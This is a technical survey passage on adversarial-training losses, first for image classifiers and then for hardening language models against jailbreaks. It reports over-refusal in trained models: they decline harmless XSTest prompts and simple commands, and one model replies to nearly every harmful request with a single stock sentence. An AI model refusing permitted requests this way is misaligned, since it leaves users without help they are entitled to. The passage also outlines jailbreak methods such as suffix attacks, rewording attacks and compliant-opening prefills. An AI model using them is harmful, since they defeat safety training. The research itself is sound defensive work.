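Xu and colleagues also measured how a single step of plain adversarial training moves the boundary. For about 29% of the correctly classified images within 8 of the boundary, it moved closer. Their method, DyART, therefore puts a loss directly on the input margin R:

exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

DyART's loss is an exponential function of the distance an attacker must cover, rather than the score. Its slope gives more weight to images closer to the decision boundary. In one step from an ordinarily trained network, DyART moved the boundary closer to 15.3% of the images that were within a distance of 4 from it, compared with 29.2% for plain adversarial training.

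The exponential shape cannot have had much to do with this on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and r₀ to 16/255, so the slope only falls from 1 to e^(−0.19), or 0.83, and an image on the boundary has about 1.2 times the weight of one at the cut-off. Over that range the loss is almost a straight line, like a hinge loss on distance. On Tiny-ImageNet, where α was 5 and r₀ was 32/255, the ratio was still only 1.9.

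In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to find out which parts of DyART matter. They modified an older method by Elsayed and colleagues, which applies a hinge loss to an estimate of the input margin that takes little compute. All the networks were VGG-16s tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. APGD-CE is the part of AutoAttack that increases cross-entropy.

| Method | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
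|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss on estimated margin | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| Same, exponential loss, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| Same, exponential loss, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Hinge loss with more accurate margins | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| Full DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the exponential loss is very beneficial. With both losses at a weight of 25, the exponential loss did slightly worse than the hinge loss. The large gain appeared only when they multiplied the weight by 40, which they did not try with the hinge loss, and nearly all of that gain disappeared under AutoAttack.

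The DyART paper credits the method's real robustness to its accurate gradient of the input margin. This is plausible, because the older method holds the denominator of its margin estimate constant during training and so follows the wrong gradient. But DyART also uses the exponential loss, the large weight and a smoothed boundary, and no experiment removes only the accurate gradient. The study also lacks a plain adversarial training baseline.

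### Limiting how far the boundary moves

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) argues that a uniform budget pushes the boundary too far from some images. An image near another class can end up deep inside that class's region when the attack moves it by the full budget, and training on it then reduces clean accuracy.

The MMAT method uses a budget of 5 for images closest to the boundary, 10 for those further away and 15 for the furthest. It does not attack misclassified images. In the experiments, MMAT uses the highest class score in place of distance because it needs no extra computation. The loss on attacked images is MART's cross-entropy with a margin term. A second term keeps the network's scores on clean images close to those of a teacher trained at a budget of 6, which further limits how far the boundary moves.

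With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MMAT raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.3% over plain adversarial training. Its accuracy rose by 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.8 under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 48.3% for TRADES. On SVHN, MMAT was less accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack (52.1% compared with 53.4%), but its clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher. The main benefit of MMAT is therefore higher clean accuracy at similar robustness.

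Liang and colleagues also replaced one part of the method at a time. Robustness fell when they used plain cross-entropy, and also when they gave every correctly classified image the same budget. They did not change both together, so which loss works better could depend on the budgets. Attacking misclassified images lowered both accuracies, whereas in MART's experiments, leaving such images unattacked drastically reduced robustness. MMAT's teacher may explain the disagreement, but neither paper tests this.

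When a method sets budgets from the state of the network, changing the loss can also change the budgets. In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), one such scheme gave CIFAR-10 images budgets from 4.6 to 14.1 with plain adversarial training, but from 5.7 to 12.0 with TRADES. Comparing losses under this scheme therefore also means comparing different budgets.

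### How much accuracy robustness requires

Clean accuracy falls steeply in the experiments with large budgets. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) partly answers, for two classes, whether robustness makes this unavoidable. It compares the decision regions of the best ordinary classifier with those of the best robust one. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it may have corners. The result also requires the class probabilities to separate at a steady rate on either side of the boundary.

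An earlier bound by Morris and Murray scaled as ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so at ε = 0.03 this factor is 0.999 and barely tightens the bound. The square root of ε is 0.17. These figures do not predict an actual distance, which also depends on the unknown constants.

The theorem covers the 0-1 loss and allows any function as the classifier, so it does not rank surrogate losses or describe which classifier training produces. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite datasets, but the number of examples it needs grows faster than ε^(−3d/2). For CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.03, that number has about 7,000 digits. For networks that fit all their attacked training data, *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) requires a budget below a third of the training set's separation distance, and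 its error bound improves as the budget shrinks.

### Whether the best loss changes with the budget

The ranking of losses does change with the test budget. Xu and colleagues tuned each method for a budget of 8 and then ran AutoAttack at five budgets on WideResNet-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
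| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MART | 83.37% | 76.58% | 70.19% | 52.91% | 35.16% | 18.80% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

Plain adversarial training beats TRADES at budgets of 2 and 4, but trails it by 5.5 points at 16. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain training ranks ahead of TRADES, and TRADES ahead of MART, at budgets of 2 and 4, but this order reverses from 8 upwards. DyART performs best at every budget on this dataset.

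A larger training budget can produce a similar shift without a new loss. In Ding and colleagues' results, doubling the training budget from 8 to 16 lowered clean accuracy, left accuracy at 8 almost unchanged and raised accuracy at 16 by 10 points. Gowal and colleagues found a smaller effect at a test budget of 8. TRADES led plain adversarial training by 1.1 points when both used a training budget of 8. Raising plain training's budget to 9.6 reduced the lead to 0.1 points, and plain training then had the higher clean accuracy. They report that a larger budget did not improve TRADES in the same way. With 500,000 extra images, the larger budget closed only about a third of the gap.

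A comparison at one shared training budget can therefore favour a loss only because that budget suits it. None of these experiments finds the best training budget for each loss at each test budget. Liu's square-loss experiments vary the training budget but not the test budget. None of the experiments tests the exponential loss of the score margin, the ramp loss or the shifted sigmoid.

A full comparison would also need to raise the attack budget gradually for every loss, since otherwise a loss could be judged poor only because training failed at the start. This matters most for the ramp loss, which is flat, and so gives no training signal, for images that the attacker can already flip. Raising the budget slowly would keep more images on the sloping part of the ramp loss, and might make this loss, which has better consistency guarantees, usable in a deep network.

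## Losses for adversarial training of language models

A chat model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone rewords it or adds a string of odd text. Researchers call such inputs jailbreaks. Adversarial training against them keeps the min-max structure but changes most of its components. The model produces text instead of a class, so each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y that the model should prefer and a harmful answer ŷ that it should reject. The attacker tries to make ŷ more likely.

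The attack budget changes too. Real attackers edit text, which can't be changed in the small steps that gradient methods use, so searching for text attacks during training is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead attacks the embeddings, the vectors into which a language model first converts tokens (words or parts of words). The training attack takes ten gradient steps, and its budget lets it move every vector in the request by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. This needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks. But most of the moved vectors match no real token, so only experiments can show whether the robustness extends to text attacks.

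### Raising one likelihood and lowering another

The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues' first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises the average of

−ln f(y | x + δ) + ln f(ŷ | x + δ) − ln f(y′ | x′)

where f is the likelihood under the model, δ is the attack, and x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and a good answer to it. The three terms are the toward loss, the away loss and the utility loss. If the refusal margin m is the log-likelihood of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer, the first two terms add up to −m. As a function of this margin the loss is a straight line, with no tail at all.

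The toward loss cannot fall below zero, and its slope approaches zero as the refusal becomes certain. The away loss has no lower bound, and halving the likelihood of ŷ lowers it by 0.69 whether that likelihood is one half or one in a billion. For a single harmful token with probability q, the slope of the away loss with respect to the token's score is 1 − q, so it is steepest when the token is already very unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away loss tended to dominate training, and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests.

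Their remedy is a cut-off, below which the loss keeps only a thousandth of its slope. For most models the away cut-off is −5, which corresponds to a likelihood of about 0.7%. (The printed formula flattens the loss above the cut-off instead, which would defeat the purpose.)

R2D2's away loss, −ln(1 − f(ŷ | x + δ)), has a lower bound. Its gradient is that of the CAT version multiplied by f/(1 − f), so it shrinks exponentially as the harmful answer becomes less likely. For long answers, it can shrink too early. If the model gives each of 50 harmful tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a likelihood of about 0.000014, so the gradient is tiny even though the model is still likely to comply. That may be why Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model trained with this loss that was both robust and useful.

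Without a cut-off, an away loss can make harmful answers extremely unlikely. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) removed the cut-offs because this improved robustness. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) then measured the effect on the version of Qwen2.5-14B that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues released. The log-probability of harmful answers had fallen by an average of 105.8 per token, which corresponds to an average drop in probability by a factor of about 10⁴⁶ per token. The log-probability of generic refusals had also fallen, by 45.5 per token. Only the model's own stock refusal had become more likely, and one sentence made up 99.66% of its replies to harmful requests.

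### CAPO and the choice between DPO and IPO

CAT's first two terms resemble direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy, f₀, from before training. In the adversarial version, the copy sees the request without the attack:

h = [ln f(y | x + δ) − ln f₀(y | x)] − [ln f(ŷ | x + δ) − ln f₀(ŷ | x)]

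A positive h means that the attacked model favours the refusal more than the original model did without an attack. The two candidate losses are

DPO: ln(1 + e^(−βh))

IPO: (h − 1/(2β))²

where IPO stands for identity preference optimisation and β is a positive constant. CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues' second method, uses IPO. (Their printed objective puts a minus sign before the square, which would push h away from its target.) DPO is the logistic loss of βh, so it is an exponential-type loss. IPO is a square loss with a finite target. With β = 0.25, the losses pull h upwards with these strengths:

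| Loss | h = 0 | h = 2 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, toward and away terms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 4 | 0 | −16 |

Xhonneux and colleagues chose IPO because it is less prone to overfitting. In their data, the refusal is always the preferred answer. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that DPO then pushes the gap between the two answers towards infinity, however heavily it penalises departures from the original model. Exponential-type losses cause the same endless growth in linear classifiers on separable data. IPO stops widening the gap at h = 1/(2β). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not, but Xhonneux and colleagues report no results for a DPO model trained under attack.

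They also argue, too optimistically, that CAPO needs no utility data because it implicitly keeps the model close to the original. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, only two of which appear in the data. IPO fixes only the ratio between those two, so any amount of probability can move to the third. CAPO also has no term for harmless requests.

A finite target can also be too low. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), a model can reach zero IPO loss and still prefer the rejected answer if the original model preferred it by more than 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, a harmful answer that starts 5 ahead in log-likelihood would still be 3 ahead at zero loss.

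Xhonneux and colleagues tested both methods on two small models. The GCG attack adds a suffix to the request, and the PAIR attack uses a second language model to reword it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 40 | 97.5 | 69.4 |
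| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 40 | 65 | 67.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 90 | 67.2 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70 | 27.5 | 100 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5 | 15 | 100 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 100 | 37.5 |

CAPO is clearly better than CAT on Phi-3-mini, but the result on Gemma is mixed. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the attack budget and the number of epochs also differed. The listed budget is 0.3 for CAT on both models, and 0.1 on Gemma and 0.05 on Phi-3-mini for CAPO, which also trained for four times as many epochs. The attack during training clearly matters, because training with the same IPO loss but no attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points.

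The harmless requests are 40 simple commands, such as "Tell me a story", worded like the harmful requests used in training. A model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them, although it would tell a story when asked politely. Its MMLU score was normal, because researchers usually run that test without the chat format that triggers the refusals.

### Perturbing and retraining hidden activations

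Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's hidden activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) do this at four layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit. The learner again minimises a toward loss and an away loss, and the attacker minimises the same losses with the two answers swapped. To preserve usefulness, the researchers either mix in ordinary fine-tuning or penalise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on harmless prompts. The KL penalty generally worked better.

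Other methods change the model's internal representations more directly. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) removes the features associated with refusal from the activations, then trains the model to refuse anyway. It needs no away loss, so its training loss on harmful requests cannot fall below zero. Circuit breakers penalise similarity between the model's activations on harmful text and those of the original model, while keeping its activations on harmless text close to the original's. That penalty also has a lower bound, but it does not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer.

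Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues compared these approaches on Llama-3-8B. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of five methods produced a harmful answer. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with text attacks during training.

| Training | Any attack succeeds | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
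| CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| LAT | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 94% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| *MixAT* | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

Circuit breakers' score on XSTest is not comparable with other scores because their training data included XSTest. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but those requests were chosen less for their resemblance to harmful ones than XSTest's were.

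The last row of the table shows Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues' own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT). It uses the same loss as the CAT model, including the KL penalty, but trains on many natural rewordings of each harmful request, generated by a second language model. Raising the number of rewordings per request from 1 to 16 cut the strongest attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. As with image networks, broader training data has so far helped more than any change of loss.

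### Exponential weights on the hardest requests

An exponential loss does appear in one of the newer methods, though under another name. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average loss over harmful requests with

T · ln(average of e^(L/T))

where L is the loss on one request and T controls how unequal the weights are. For CAT, L is −m apart from the cut-offs, so this is T times the logarithm of the average exponential loss of m/T. If two requests have refusal margins 3 apart, the harder one gets 20 times the weight at T = 1 and 1.8 times at T = 5. For CAPO, the exponent contains a squared error, so the weights can grow faster still.

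The WARDEN method either learns T gradually or solves for it in each batch, with a limit on how far the weights may deviate from being equal. Attack success below is the average over four attacks.

| Base method and model | Attack success: equal weights / T learned / T solved | Harmless requests answered: equal weights / T learned / T solved |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, Zephyr-7B | 7.5% / 3.9% / 6.3% | 90% / 100% / 97.5% |
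| CAT, Mistral-7B | 10.0% / 5.6% / 5.8% | 100% / 95% / 95% |
| CAT, Llama-3-8B | 6.3% / 0% / 4.5% | 100% / 65% / 100% |
| CAPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.6% / 19.8% / 12.1% | 97.5% / 55% / 47.5% |
| CAPO, Mistral-7B | 44.1% / 38.6% / 20.6% | 97.5% / 95% / 95% |

Attack success falls in every row, but in two rows the trained model also refuses many simple requests. The smaller gains are uncertain because the test used 40 harmful requests and results varied between versions of the same model. A publicly released CAT version of Llama-3-8B scored 1.3%, while the version retrained by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues scored 6.3%. On Mistral, allowing more unequal weights lowered attack success up to a point and then raised it, much as heavy weights on hard images can do harm.

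CAPO's finite target may explain its weak result on Mistral. The original Mistral complied with 80% of plain harmful requests, so it probably strongly preferred many of the harmful answers. On Llama-2, which complied with only 2.5%, CAPO reduced attack success to zero without reweighting.

### Perturbation size and prompt length

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove a theorem on why training on embedding attacks helps against changes to the input. They study simplified transformers that solve regression problems with a squared loss. Their upper bound on the error under attack falls as the embedding budget ε grows. But their formula for the trained model implies that, if the embedding matrix stays the same, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. A very large budget therefore makes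 the model stable by making it ignore its prompt, much like the collapse of a linear classifier to w = 0.

Evidence from real models is limited. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that a larger ε makes models more robust but less useful, while in their appendix they describe the opposite trend for the same experiment.

Adversarial training can make a model's answers much worse even when the attack budget is small. Fu and Wang found that CAT with ε = 0.05 reduced how often a judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers to those of an older model from 91% to 16%. In earlier tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT lowered the MMLU score of a slightly older Mistral-7B by only 3.6 points. Fu and Wang's method adds a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, and it raised the preference rate to 29%. However, they also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from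 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain the improvement. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little consistent difference.

For attacks that add a suffix, the suffix's length is a natural measure of the budget. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves for a similar simplified model that the error bound depends on √M_test/M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. An attack four times as long therefore calls for training suffixes only twice as long. The paper's experiments used text attacks and a loss with toward and utility terms but no away term. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% on all five models.

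This measure is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks that reword the request. On Vicuna-7B, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of PAIR, one such attack, from 84% to 42%, but training with 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%.

### What carries over from classifiers

Exponential-type losses also tend to make scores grow without limit in language models, but a positive margin no longer proves that an attack fails. For a two-class classifier, a positive score margin everywhere within the attack budget is such a proof. For a language model, a positive refusal margin shows only that one particular refusal is more likely than one particular harmful answer. If their probabilities are 1% and 0.1%, the other 98.9% belongs to other texts, which may include the same harmful answer in different words.

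Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that if a model could set its next-token probabilities independently after every possible opening, two models could have the same training loss even if one always turned back and refused after a compliant opening that the loss never covers and the other never did. Real networks share weights between openings, so the result shows which behaviors the loss allows but doesn't predict which one training will produce. But when the researchers started the DAT model's answer with eight tokens of compliance, its direct refusals disappeared and it mostly produced broken text.

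Their alternative, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), has the attacked model write its own answer. If a judge rates the answer harmful, training lowers the model's KL divergence at each token from a frozen copy that sees the original request. If K is the total divergence over the rest of the answer, the two models' chances of eventually refusing differ by at most √(K/2). Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points therefore requires K ≤ 0.02, or an average of 0.0002 per token over 100 tokens. This is a demanding requirement, and the guarantee helps only if the frozen copy itself refuses.

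| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues had measured 18% for DAT on Qwen. Most of the difference comes from PAIR, which never succeeded in their test but succeeded on 35% of requests in this one. GCG, which aims for a fixed harmful answer, succeeded on only 6%. An away loss may weaken such attacks by making particular wordings improbable, without making the model equally safe against other attacks.

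The thresholds at which convex losses stop being consistent have no direct counterpart in adversarial training of language models. They depend on a stated ε, whereas DAT sets ε to infinity and limits only the number of attack steps. They are also derived for an attacker that can alter examples of both classes. In the methods for language models, the attacker alters only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe at every budget, and only the loss terms for harmless requests penalize it.

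Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed the harmless prompts from one round of training on Llama-3-8B. The share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 75.6% to zero with ASD, and from 40.4% to 1.2% with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. Keeping those prompts prevents total refusal, but after five rounds the Qwen model still refused 68% of the XSTest prompts in which a word such as "kill" has a harmless second meaning, up from 8% before training.
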